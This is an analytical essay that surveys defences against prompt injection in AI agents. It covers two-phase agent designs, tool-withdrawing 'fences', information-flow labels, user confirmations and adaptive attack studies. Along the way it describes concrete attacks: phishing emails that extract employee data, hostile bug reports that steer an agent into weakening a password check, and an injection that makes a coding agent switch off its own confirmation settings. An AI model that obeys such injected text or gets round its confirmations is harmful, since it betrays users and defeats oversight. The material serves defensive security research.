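Early injections were often plain commands, placed in a Wikipedia article for example, and models with no training against them often obeyed. OpenAI says the most effective attacks now look more like a con. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Among ordinary office tasks, it asked for an employee's name and address to be sent to a supposed compliance system, and it claimed the assistant already had permission. The attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

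A filter could detect that this email was an attack only if it had information showing that the compliance system was not the company's own. OpenAI says that detecting such an attack amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A detector that screens a handoff has the same problem, and usually has less of the original text to work with.

Companies already face this problem with customer service staff. An employee who can issue refunds talks to strangers, some of whom make threats or falsely say that a refund never arrived. The company gives the employee rules but expects some customers to get around them, so its software also caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends putting an agent under the same controls as a human in its position.

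The comparison separates two ways of reducing the harm:

expected loss = number of attempts × success rate × loss per success

Training and detectors reduce how often attacks succeed, and a cap limits the loss from each one that does. If an attacker made 1,000 attempts against a $50 cap on each refund, and 4.7% succeeded, as in the adaptive test of Twin Agent, the company would lose about $2,350. A daily limit of $500 on all refunds would hold the day's loss to $500 at any success rate, but once attackers had used it up, honest customers would get no refunds for the rest of the day.

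For ChatGPT, OpenAI looks for combinations of a *source*, which lets an attacker influence the system, and a *sink*, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A two-phase agent puts the source in the analysis phase and the sink in the execution phase, but the text passed between the phases still connects them.

OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The system then either shows the user the information and requests confirmation, or blocks the transmission and prompts the agent to try another way. Safe Url also covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches in its Deep Research tool. Small applications that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox that prompts the user for consent to unexpected communications.

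OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses. It gives no figures for that or for how many of the remaining attacks Safe Url catches. The safeguards it describes mainly prevent leaks, so they may not stop a harmful change to a user's own code, which need not send anything to anyone.

### Withdrawing a tool after an untrusted read

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* examines a stricter limit, which takes tools away once the agent has read something untrusted. In its main example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email.

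1. A trusted planner fixes the plan, which is to look up Alice's account number, read the email and show her a summary. The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan does not use.
2. The agent looks up the number and asks to read the email. The monitor, a program that controls every tool call and every untrusted read, allows this and withdraws the web tool.
3. The email tells the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's server, with the account number in the address.
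4. The model obeys, the monitor refuses the call, and the agent goes on to show Alice the summary.

The email has completely misled the model, but the attacker learns nothing. Without the withdrawal, called a *fence* in the paper, the attacker would receive the account number.

The paper judges the agent against a reference agent, which has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted content. A leak occurs when two runs have the same attacker input but different secrets, and the attacker sees different results. The agent is *relatively secure* if

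leaks(agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent)

This definition allows disclosures the user intended. If Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request would not. If the injection also obtains a password reset code, the agent fails the test, because a genuine meeting request would not have revealed the code.

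The main theorem says that a fence makes every plan relatively secure, however persuasive the attacker's text, if it withdraws every tool an injection can call and never returns them. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical arguments, has verified the proof. The theorem assumes that:

- each injection causes a single tool call, and the model does not decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's answers;
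- the attacker sees the content and order of outgoing messages, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals;
- the attacker cannot write to any source that the system treats as trusted.

The agent also has to lose the tool before it reads the email. Otherwise, an injection in the email can make the agent use the tool before losing it. Returning the tool is dangerous while the email is still in the model's context, so the paper proposes returning tools only in a fresh session, with everything untrusted cleared from the context.

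A fence suits the summariser because its plan never uses the web after reading the email. An assistant that has to answer the email would lose the tool it needs. This loss doesn't affect whether the assistant meets the definition of security, because the reference agent loses the tool too. Even a monitor that refused every call would meet the definition, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

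The theorem also applies only to agents that fix their plan before they first read untrusted content. Without a fixed plan, there is no reference agent to compare against. Twin Agent's execution phase chooses each command as it goes, so the proof does not cover it.

### Checking what the agent does with a tool

A less drastic limit is to keep the tool and check each call. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), a companion paper, extends the comparison with a reference agent from leaks to unwanted actions. An agent has *relative integrity* if an attacker can make it take only actions that some input could also make the reference agent take, given the same instructions and trusted data from the user.

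Suppose the user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice tells the agent to make a second payment to Mallory and the agent obeys, it violates relative integrity, because no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice. Obeying an instruction to change the payee from Bob to Mallory doesn't violate it, because the reference agent would pay Mallory if the invoice named her as payee. In that case, the attacker gains nothing by writing an instruction instead of a false invoice. But the user still loses the money, so an agent can meet this standard and remain easy to defraud.

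Dongol also models a banking attack from AgentDojo, in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. Withdrawing the payment tool when the agent reads the bill stops the attack but leaves the real bill unpaid. Restricting payments to the user's known payees blocks the attacker's account and still lets the agent pay the real bill. Together, the two papers show that the effect of a limit depends heavily on its exact form.

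| Limit | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the payment tool after the bill is read | Any injected payment | The agent cannot pay the real bill |
| Allow only known payees | A payment to a stranger | A second payment to a known payee |
| Allow one outgoing message | A second message | The injection can use up the allowance first |
| User approves the next use of a tool | Use without an approval | The injection can use the approval for its own message |
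| User approves one exact message | Any other message | Message timing can reveal some information |

A limit also fails if the agent can change it. Dongol models a flaw reported in GitHub Copilot's agent mode, which asked users to confirm terminal commands but could edit files in the workspace without asking. One of these files could hold a setting that turns off all confirmations. An injection in a source file could make the agent change that setting and then run a command without confirmation. Later versions of the editor, Visual Studio Code, ask the user before the agent edits the workspace's settings files.

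The companion paper applies the same reasoning to *enclaves*, protected areas of a processor that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. Developers sometimes move parts of an enclave's program outside it, and an attacker who controls the computer can then use those parts to feed false values back in. Here the reference is the same program kept entirely inside the enclave. Dongol proves several divided programs secure, assuming that the hardware protection works and ignoring side channels, such as clues from the computer's power use.

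In one of them, the enclave has to find a key in a table, and an index outside the enclave suggests where to look. If the enclave checks that the suggested slot holds the right key, and searches the table itself when it doesn't, a false suggestion cannot change the answer. If the enclave uses the slot without checking it, an attacker who controls the index chooses the answer.

A handoff that names a faulty line of code is like the index's suggestion. The execution phase can check that the line exists, but to check that it causes the fault, it needs evidence the attacker did not supply, such as a failing test written by the project's own developers. When the stranger's report is the only evidence that anything is wrong, the execution phase may have nothing to check the handoff against.

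### Is the handoff trusted or untrusted?

A fence reacts when the agent reads something untrusted. In a two-phase design, the execution phase never reads the original material, so the developer has to decide how the monitor should treat the text passed on by the analysis phase.

Suppose the monitor treats the analysis phase's text as untrusted. When the bug-fixing agent's execution phase reads that text to learn which file and lines to repair, the monitor withdraws the tools for editing code and submitting patches. The agent now knows where the bug is but cannot fix it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) raises the same objection to designs that never let the privileged model read untrusted content.

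If the monitor treats the handoff as trusted, it detects no untrusted read, and the execution phase keeps all its tools. The execution phase can then use any of them to obey a carried instruction in the handoff. The fence theorem also no longer applies in this case, because an attacker who has hijacked the analysis phase can write to a source the system treats as trusted. For the same reason, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* rules out a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations as a trusted source.

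Even if the execution phase starts in a fresh session with none of the original text, the handoff can bring the attacker's words back in.

Research on information-flow control, the kind of labelling FIDES uses, mostly favours the cautious label. In *SPA*, for instance, the quarantined model's answer takes on the labels of everything that model read, so rewriting an attacker's text cannot make it trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that nobody can yet trace how a language model combines its inputs, so a system has to assume every input affected the output.

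Labels therefore tend to spread until they cover most of what an agent does. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) studies this *label creep* and names two ways to reduce it: isolating the agents' contexts better and removing labels under controlled conditions.

Randori's endorsements remove labels in this way. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. The category is initially untrusted, so the system would block it from the email tool. The program first restricts it to the permitted categories, then endorses it for this use. *APPA* (2026) adds a predeclared limit on how far a relabelling can go, so an unvetted classifier cannot label its own output fully trusted.

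*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* states that a sanitised handoff can be trusted completely if the model finds no instruction in it, whatever the attacker writes. The agent then behaves exactly like the reference agent, under any monitor. The paper suggests values that fit a fixed schema as one way to meet this condition. Twin Agent's short hints do not meet it, since some of them got past the detector and caused the malicious action.

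An endorsed yes-or-no answer can still authorise too much. Dongol describes a support desk where a quarantined model checks whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and the agent releases the order details if the answer is yes. An attacker who doesn't know the credential writes that the desk has already verified the sender. The model outputs yes, and the agent releases the details.

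Dongol found a similar weakness in recorded games of Tensor Trust, in which players write prompts to guard accounts with access codes. One 18-character input got past the defences of 43 accounts. Dongol selected these accounts as examples, so they do not show how common the weakness is. The remedy is to have the model copy out the credential and ordinary software compare it with the real one. The handoff then supplies the evidence, but a model that the attacker can influence no longer makes the decision.

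Dongol shows that a fence also prevents injected actions, under similar assumptions. But this result does not cover a quarantined model's answers, which reach the tools inside calls that the plan already contains. Dongol therefore has to prove separately that each design with a quarantined model is secure.

A middle option is to treat the handoff as untrusted but withdraw only the tools the task doesn't need. The bug-fixing agent could lose network access but keep its editing tool. The theorem covers only the withdrawn tools, so the remaining risk is that the agent could be misled into making harmful edits.

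### Can the user catch what the monitor misses?

Asking the user to approve each use of a dangerous tool avoids some of this difficulty, because the execution phase can then keep the tool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend confirmation for sensitive actions where time allows, but warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe ones.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that organises files by running commands on the user's computer. If it asked before every command, the user would have to approve many that only an expert could understand, and an attacker could probably disguise a harmful command as a routine one. They also note that even an assistant limited to finding and moving files could collect sensitive ones and put them on a public network drive, using commands that each look normal on their own.

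Confirmation works better for email, because the user asked for the message and can read it before it goes out. It is still harder on a voice assistant than on a desktop screen, and even a careful reader could miss data hidden in non-printing characters. Beurer-Kellner et al. advise against skipping confirmation for emails to coworkers, since an injected message might ask a coworker to approve something dangerous or ignore a security alert.

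They describe attacks in which a hijacked coding agent avoids triggering a confirmation. The agent can add a line of code that imports a malicious package instead of downloading the package itself. When the program fails to compile, the user may install the package without suspecting anything. The agent can also write a web request into the code instead of making the request itself.

Another problem arises if a two-phase agent explains its requests for approval. Its reason for needing a new library may come from a compromised handoff, so the user would be judging the action by the attacker's account of it. It would help to ask rarely and to show the exact action and where each value came from. Safe Url comes close to this, because it interrupts only when it detects that the agent is about to send information out, and it shows the user that information.

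### What limits would catch in the bug-fixing agent

If a hostile bug report has misled the analysis phase and the execution phase relies on the handoff, how much limiting its actions helps depends on how different the attacker's goal is from an ordinary repair.

| Harmful action | Limit that could stop it | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Send access keys to an outside server | No network access | Small if everything the tests need is already installed |
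| Turn off the agent's own safeguards | Settings files out of its reach | Small for most repairs |
| Create or delete an unrelated file | A list of files it may change | Some repairs involve files nobody expected |
| Add a malicious library | A list of approved libraries | Some repairs need a new library |
| Write a web request into the project's code | A sandbox during testing | The request can still run after release |
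| Remove a working security check | Tests that cover the check | Many projects lack such tests |

The first two limits rarely interfere with the agent's work, because very few repairs require it to contact a stranger's server or change its own permissions. The limits on files and libraries need more care. If software builds the list of permitted files from the handoff, an attacker who controls the analysis phase can add files to it, so the list has to come from the developer or the user.

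Many of the attacks by Jacob and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues asked the agent to create or delete an unrelated file. A rule against creating or deleting files would have stopped these attacks, and a monitor could have enforced it even in an undivided agent. But the rule would also have blocked any real repair that needed a new file.

Removing a security check is different, because the agent uses the same tools in the same way as it would for a genuine repair. Capping the size of the change would not help, since disabling a check may take only one line. The project's tests might catch the removal if someone has written a test for that check and the agent cannot edit the tests.

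Dongol's standard would probably not classify this as an attack either, if it could be applied to an agent without a fixed plan. An agent that never obeys injections could make the same edit if given a different bug report, just as it could pay Mallory if given a different invoice.

The last safeguard is often the person who reviews the patch before it is merged. The reviewer sees a small change to the file named in the bug report, with an explanation that fits the report. To spot the problem, the reviewer has to know what the check was for.

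## Whether a false finding counts as a breach

An agent may remove a working security check because it obeyed an injected instruction or because it believed a false account of a bug. Either way, the project is left with the same vulnerability. Researchers disagree about whether the second case is a security failure, and so about which attacks a defence must stop to count as secure.

### What the definitions cover

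Jacob and colleagues define a prompt injection as any input that makes a model deviate from its given task, which excludes a bogus report that only misleads the agent about the bug. They concede that such a report could still harm the agent's "utility", but that term understates harm such as disabling a password check.

The exclusion is practical. No defence based on types could guarantee true findings, because software can check that a field holds an integer but not that the integer is correct.

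But a false finding can arise either because a stranger's report misleads an analysis phase that is doing its task, or because text in the report instructs the analysis phase to give a false answer. An analysis phase that follows such an instruction is no longer doing its task, which is a prompt injection by Jacob and colleagues' definition. They can exclude this case only by applying the definition to the execution phase alone.

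*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect injection as an agent acting on a command from a source with no authority to give one. One author examined all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a benchmark for web agents. For each task, the author could think of a routine situation in which a real user would want the same action, so the action alone doesn't reveal an attack.

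Their framework also tests whether the agent's objective is authorised, whether each action serves it, and whether information stays within its proper boundaries. A false finding that contains no command can seem to pass all these tests. Editing sound code doesn't serve the objective of fixing a bug, but a monitor could detect that only with prior knowledge that the finding was false.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, take a broader view, although the two papers share an author, Dawn Song. One of the four properties they require of a secure agent is *judgment integrity*:

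J(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = J(*q*, *d*)

Here *q* is the user's query, *d* is the untrusted data, J is the agent's decision, and δ is any inserted text that doesn't change the correct answer. For example, a sentence calling a paper under review the best work in its field doesn't improve the research. An agent that raises the paper's score because of that sentence has failed, even though it hasn't misused any tool.

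Qu and colleagues say that CaMeL fully protects against injected instructions and unauthorised data flows, but does not protect the agent's judgement at all. They argue that isolation can't protect judgement, because an agent reviewing a paper has to read the paper to judge it.

Their equation handles flattery better than it handles lies. If an applicant adds a job she never held to her résumé, her real experience hasn't changed, so her score shouldn't either. But Qu and colleagues define the correct answer as the one "a correct reasoner would produce", and a correct reasoner with only the résumé would also raise the score. The definition covers this lie only if the reasoner can check facts outside the document.

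The table applies the three definitions to four cases.

| Case | Jacob and colleagues | Siu and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug report requests an unrelated file and the agent creates it | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A stranger's comment passes for a maintainer's and the agent runs its command | Probably not | Breach | Breach |
| A paper praises itself and gets a better review | No breach | Probably not | Breach |
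| A résumé lists an invented job and gets a higher score | No breach | Probably not | Unclear |

### How readily agents believe false material

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two advertisements for airline tickets. One tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. The other promises a 90% refund that the seller doesn't intend to pay. A detector could find the instruction in the first, but the wording of the second doesn't show that the promise is false.

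Schlichtkrull had 19 models play a research agent that decides whether to include a document in a summary for the user. The 60 fictional cases covered fake charities, worthless products, and false claims about finance, health, law and politics. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, but still included 61.7% of the documents. Three models included 98.3%, and the average was 88.6%. For fake charities, the average was 99.5%.

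This resembles a free-text handoff, where the analysis phase decides what the execution phase will read. But every case was an attack, so the results don't show whether the models could tell false documents from honest ones. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and including a document in a summary is a smaller mistake than sending money to a fake charity.

Job applicants already use false content. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) divided the hidden text in real résumés into instructions and professional content, such as lists of skills or invented experience. Professional content accounted for 90.5% of the malicious résumés in one collection and 95.7% in another. One explanation it offers is that screening systems often sort a résumé into fields before scoring it, and an invented job fits a field for experience better than an instruction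 to the model does. A structured handoff may therefore push attackers towards false findings.

These figures count attempts, not successes, and some of the hidden skills may be real. *ResumeShield* (2026), apparently describing the same study, reports hidden injections in about 1% of roughly 200,000 résumés. It also cites controlled experiments in which self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when candidates were similar and few of them did it, but the advantage disappeared when many did.

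Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, attacked agents by making the model mistake part of a message for a separate record, with a sender or author of the attacker's choosing, even though ordinary software reads the message correctly. The false maintainer case in the table is one of their attacks, and it worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The user had asked for the maintainer's fix, so the agent was doing its task but was mistaken about who had written the comment.

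In Choi and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, 53 of 108 such attacks succeeded against an agent using GPT-5.2, compared with about two of 935 standard instruction injections. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the standard injections are old and public, while Choi and colleagues wrote the new attacks themselves. The same model followed almost all the injections in Hu and colleagues' bug reports, so it doesn't resist injected instructions in general.

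A detector trained on injections flagged none of the 108 attacks. CaMeL without its policies, which works like the Dual LLM pattern, let 27 succeed because its quarantined model extracted the wrong values. With strict tracking of where data came from, no attacks succeeded, though this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%. That version completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

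### Could an honest-looking document do the same harm?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that a malicious file may pass as an invoice, or that a résumé may raise its own score, because an attacker could get the same result with an honest-looking document. They reason the same way about a product recommender that reduces each review to fixed categories such as "good price" and "easy to use". A malicious review can claim every category, but a glowing review would do that too.

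This is a reasonable defence of a system that must accept documents from strangers. A shop that publishes customer reviews will publish some dishonest ones, whether or not a model reads them. But the defence works only when the finding is about the attacker's own document and the honest-looking version would be just as easy and safe to submit.

The invoice case fails the first condition if the attacker can edit only part of a file. Suppose an outside contractor can add comments to a confidential contract. An injection in a comment could get the contract marked as an invoice and sent to the accounts department. Replacing the file with a real invoice would send that invoice instead of the contract.

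The résumé case can fail the second. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) includes an attack that hides invented experience from human readers but not from screening software. An interviewer may ask about a false job that an applicant lists openly, but a hidden claim can raise the applicant's score without the interviewer seeing it.

The defence also fails when one model reads several sources together. A hostile review could make the model report that buyers of a rival kettle complain about leaks, even if no review mentions leaks. The attacker could instead post an honest-looking review with a false complaint, but that review could not change what the other reviewers appear to have said.

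A bug-fixing agent raises a similar problem because its analysis phase reports on code the attacker didn't write. If an attacker's bug report falsely blames the password check, a properly working analysis phase can read the code and may find that the claim is wrong. A hijacked one can skip that step and pass the claim to the execution phase as its own finding.

Drafted replies show how much harm an opaque handoff can do. Suppose a user asks an assistant to answer an outsider's email, and a quarantined model writes a reply that the privileged model sends without reading. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn that an injection could hide private information in the reply, or use it to send instructions or further injections to the user's colleagues. An outsider could email those colleagues directly, but they would have more reason to trust a message from the user's own account.

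These cases suggest a definition narrower than Qu and colleagues' but broader than Jacob and colleagues'. A false finding would count as a breach when an injection lets the attacker do more than the same lie could in an ordinary document. The false summary of other people's reviews would count, but not the invented job, which was stated openly and repeated accurately. To apply this definition, a tester would have to run the same agent on both plain lies and injections.

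### An attacker who controls every field

The typed bug-fixing handoff excludes prose but can still carry a false diagnosis. Suppose a program logs users out too early because it miscalculates when their sessions expire. The attacker's report hijacks the analysis phase and directs the repair to the password check instead.

| Item | Accurate value | Attacker's value |
|---|---|---|
| Bug category | Calculation error | Incorrect conditional logic |
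| Fix scope | Small, localised fix | Small, localised fix |
| File | Index of the session code | Index of the password check |
| Lines | Those that calculate the expiry time | Those that reject a wrong password |
| Role of these lines | Suspected to contain the bug | Suspected to contain the bug |
| Repair plan | Best of three | Worst of three |

The planner works from the false diagnosis and a clean copy of the code. It writes three plans in ordinary English that contain none of the attacker's words, but all three may assume that the password check is faulty. The execution phase would then read a fluent argument for the false finding from a model it has reason to trust.

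The judge that picks a plan has read the bug report, so the attacker can hijack the judge too. Suppose one plan adds a test, another rewrites the login condition without changing its effect, and a third relaxes the condition so that more logins succeed. The attacker can make the judge choose the third.

If the execution phase follows that plan, the real bug remains and the project gains a security hole. The existing tests might reveal the hole, but one of the eight permitted roles marks code that may need to change to complete the repair. If the attacker gives that role to the test for the password check, the execution phase could weaken the test along with the check.

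The attacker still can't use these fields to supply replacement code, a package name, a web address or a shell command, or to specify how the password check should change. If all three plans are harmless, the attacker gains little by choosing the worst. The planner or the execution phase may also detect that the code is sound. The attack works only if models that never receive the attacker's words make a harmful mistake.

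An attacker may be able to find such a mistake in advance. If the project is public and the models are available to anyone, the attacker can privately try different values until one combination produces a harmful patch, then write a report meant to produce those values. Jacob and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0%, but their injection asked for an unrelated file, so their result doesn't cover this attack.

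A free-text handoff would make the attack easier because the attacker could explain why the password check is supposedly wrong and suggest a replacement. Hu and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded this way with a short hint about a fault that didn't exist.

### Checking findings against other evidence

Schlichtkrull proposes that agents borrow the methods of automated fact-checking. The agent would choose which claims to check, look for outside evidence, assess the source, decide what to believe and explain the decision to the user. To test this, Schlichtkrull gave the models a sentence refuting each false document, a critical background check on its source, or both. The table shows how many false documents four of the models still passed on.

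| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

With both kinds of help, 18 of the 19 models passed on at most 10% of the documents. Larger models were not reliably better at using the help, and in the Llama family the smallest model resisted best.

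The test assumes someone has already found the right evidence. According to Schlichtkrull, the best fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60–65% of real-world claims, and attackers can plant false evidence where those systems search. A fake disaster charity can also ask for donations before anyone has time to investigate it.

Other claims have no published evidence. An agent can try to reproduce a reported bug, but reproducing it shows only that the program behaves as described. If a report says the login page rejects a valid user, the agent may confirm the rejection without learning that an administrator suspended the account on purpose.

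The check also has to run outside the analysis phase. Otherwise, an injection that makes the analysis phase report a false finding could also make it report that the finding passed the check.

### Separate readings and medians

Giving each document to its own model confines an injection to one finding, but some questions require comparing documents, such as whether two customers are describing the same defect. A model that reads both reviews to answer this is again exposed to an injection in either one.

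The system also needs reliable boundaries between the items it separates. Choi and colleagues tried adding random codes to field names so that an attacker couldn't convincingly imitate a record, but 31 of the 108 attacks still succeeded. These typically added a false item to a list that the model processed as a whole, such as a transaction in a payment history. The model included the false payment in its total even though the payment carried the wrong code. Ordinary software should avoid this mistake, because it would add up only the real records and treat the false one as text inside another entry.

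As long as honest ratings outnumber hostile ones, the median can't fall below the lowest honest rating or rise above the highest. It can still move a long way if the honest ratings differ widely. For example, five honest ratings of 2, 2, 3, 8 and 9 have a median of 3, but adding two hostile ratings of 10 raises it to 8.

A median can also hide a true warning. If one customer in fifty reports that a kettle caught fire, the other 49 ratings will determine the result. Nor does a median help with a bug report, which usually has one author. Even with several reports, a median of the file numbers would be meaningless, because file 200 is not a compromise between files 100 and 300.

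### What a citation can prove

Requiring the analysis phase to cite its sources lets someone compare a finding with the original text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this for their product recommender, which would quote a review for each advantage and drawback. The user would have to read the quotations and perhaps count them, since one opinion may come from a single review and another from dozens. The quotations might support the recommended product without showing why the system rejected the others. Attackers could also study which passages the system tends to quote and write reviews to match.

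An accurate quotation can still mislead by omission. In another of their examples, a chatbot answers questions about a medicine by quoting its official leaflet. Every quoted passage is genuine, but a manipulated request can make the model leave out the warning about who shouldn't take the medicine.

Citations create another problem in a split agent because the execution phase reads the attacker's words if the handoff includes the quoted passage. A safer handoff would give only a document number and the position of the passage. Software could then confirm that the passage exists and show it to a human reviewer but not to the execution phase.

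The software should also retrieve the name of the comment's author from the original record. Choi and colleagues found that the coding agents asked for approval before running the false maintainer's command, but justified the request by saying the maintainer had recommended the command. The researchers expect users to believe this explanation, though they did not test it on users. A reviewer who saw the comment with its real author's name could notice that it came from a stranger.

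## What the tests prove

In their main tests, Jacob and colleagues' typed agents, Cheng and Tsao's email assistant, and Twin Agent on bug reports all had attack success rates of zero. Each test used a fixed set of attacks that did not take the split into account. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on adaptive attack testing, argues that a fixed set measures robustness only to "a frozen distribution" of attacks, which a real attacker has no reason to stick to.

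A fixed test estimates the average success rate of its attacks, but an attacker who knows the design can look for the best attack and send only that one. Suppose one wording in a thousand always defeats a defence and all others fail. A random set of 649 attacks would have about a 52% chance (0.999^649) of containing no such wording. The measured success rate would then be zero, even though an attacker who found one of these wordings would succeed on every attempt.

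Replaying adaptive attacks against a new defense does not make the test adaptive. Cheng and Tsao replayed the LLMail-Inject emails against an analysis-execution split that no contestant had seen, so the emails were a fixed set in their test.

### Twelve defences against a more determined attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Ten of the defences mainly address prompt injection, and the other two address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules.

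In every attack, the attacker tries some injections, sees how the defended system responds, and builds the next round on those that came closest to succeeding. The attacks came from four sources: a method that calculates changes to an injection from the model's internal values, a model trained by trial and error to write injections, a search in which a model rewrites the most promising injections, and more than 500 people in an online contest.

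| Defence against injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model does not take it for instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | 96% |
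| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The remaining injection defence, Data Sentinel, uses known-answer detection. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case. In one example, the model's assigned task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. They injected a claim that its main task was to detect spam and that the text's mood was only a clue.

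These rates describe attacks produced by a long search, often guided by the detector's confidence score, so they do not mean that 90% of hostile emails would get past a detector. Attackers can still succeed without that feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants, with only limited information about the system, collectively succeeded in all of them.

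None of the 12 defences separates reading from acting, so the study does not show that split agents fail. Its results are relevant to the detector that screens the handoff and the warning in the execution phase's prompt, which some split agents rely on. No wording can add a missing tool or change a type check, so the results don't apply to those protections. Limiting the handoff's length may also help, but one injection that got past Protect AI's detector is just under 200 characters long and would fit in the hints Twin Agent allows on AgentDojo.

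A detector can also fail when attackers change their methods. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, trained a simple detector on emails from the LLMail-Inject contest to predict which ones would trigger the email tool. They measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. The detector scored 0.527 on a random sample of the contest's emails. When they trained it on the contest's first phase and tested it on the second, it scored 0.077.

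Twin Agent, AgentSys and WebMCP-Phalanx have been tested against adaptive attacks only by their own designers. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers attack their own work and also make it easy for outsiders to try. Twin Agent's 4.7% came from a limited automated search, with no human contest. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between 4.7% and the rates above 90% comes from the split and how much from a weaker search.

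### The chain from hostile text to harmful action

An attack through the handoff usually has to get through four stages:

1. the attacker's text compromises the analysis phase (*C*);
2. the attacker's content enters the handoff (*H*);
3. the handoff passes sanitisation (*S*);
4. the execution phase acts on the content (*A*).

The probability that all four happen is

P(*C*, *H*, *S*, *A*) = P(*C*) × P(*H* | *C*) × P(*S* | *C*, *H*) × P(*A* | *C*, *H*, *S*)

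The vertical bar means "given", so each term counts only the attacks that got through the stages before it. The formula therefore holds even if the stages are not independent.

| Test | Compromise and entry | Passing sanitisation | Acting | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Tsao, full defence | 63.7% together | Not tested: the validator blocked nothing | 0 of about 413 | 0 of 649 |
| Hu and colleagues, adaptive | 100% together, in a one-step test | 57 of 232 | 11 of 57 | 11 of 232 |
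| Jacob and colleagues, 2026 | Types exclude instructions | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | 0 of 180 |
| Wen and colleagues, adaptive | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | 2.06% |

Even the studies that counted stages did not separate cases where the attacker's text compromised the analysis phase from cases where it only entered it. An analysis phase can pass on an attacker's request while working properly. If an email asks for a confirmation, an accurate summary includes that request. Such an attack doesn't need to compromise the analysis phase, so the total risk is the probability that an attack compromises the analysis phase and then misleads the execution phase, plus the probability that it succeeds through an accurate summary.

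Dabirsiaghi measures entry more informatively. In his tests of coding agents that summarise their own conversations, he planted a command falsely attributed to the user. He counted separately how often the command appeared in the summary and how often the summary presented it as the user's own words. In tools such as Codex, the command often survived, but the summary attributed it to a document, so the second count was zero. Cheng and Tsao's leak rate would not distinguish between these two outcomes.

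Some attacks do not follow this chain. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes work by Triedman and colleagues in which an attack induced the orchestrator, the agent that assigns tasks to others, to call unsafe agents or functions even though the individual agents resisted the malicious request. The survey recommends recording which agent called which, as well as where the text went.

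### Why separate measurements can mislead

Hu and colleagues' results show that multiplying the two phases' rates can badly mispredict how often an attack succeeds when those rates come from separate experiments. In one-step tests, the analysis phase copied the attacker's hint every time and the execution phase never obeyed it. Multiplying 100% by 0% predicts no successful attacks, but 4.7% of the longer, complete tasks ended in the malicious action.

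Longer tasks can also weaken an attack. In one set of Dabirsiaghi's tests, the forged approval reached the summary 100% of the time, however long the conversation was. After a short conversation, the agent then ran the attacker's command almost every time. When the conversation filled the model's context window, the agent ran the command only 20–40% of the time, apparently because the approval was less prominent in the summary. These agents both read and act, so the rates don't transfer to a split agent, but they show that a short test can overstate or understate an attack's success.

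The number of turns also changes what a detector's score means. Hu and colleagues counted how many tasks had at least one malicious hint pass the detector, which was 24.6%. If each task had 30 such hints and the detector judged each one independently, the share of individual hints that passed would be only

1 − (1 − 0.246)^(1/30) ≈ 0.9%

A detector tested on single hints could therefore stop 99% of them and still leave a quarter of the tasks exposed.

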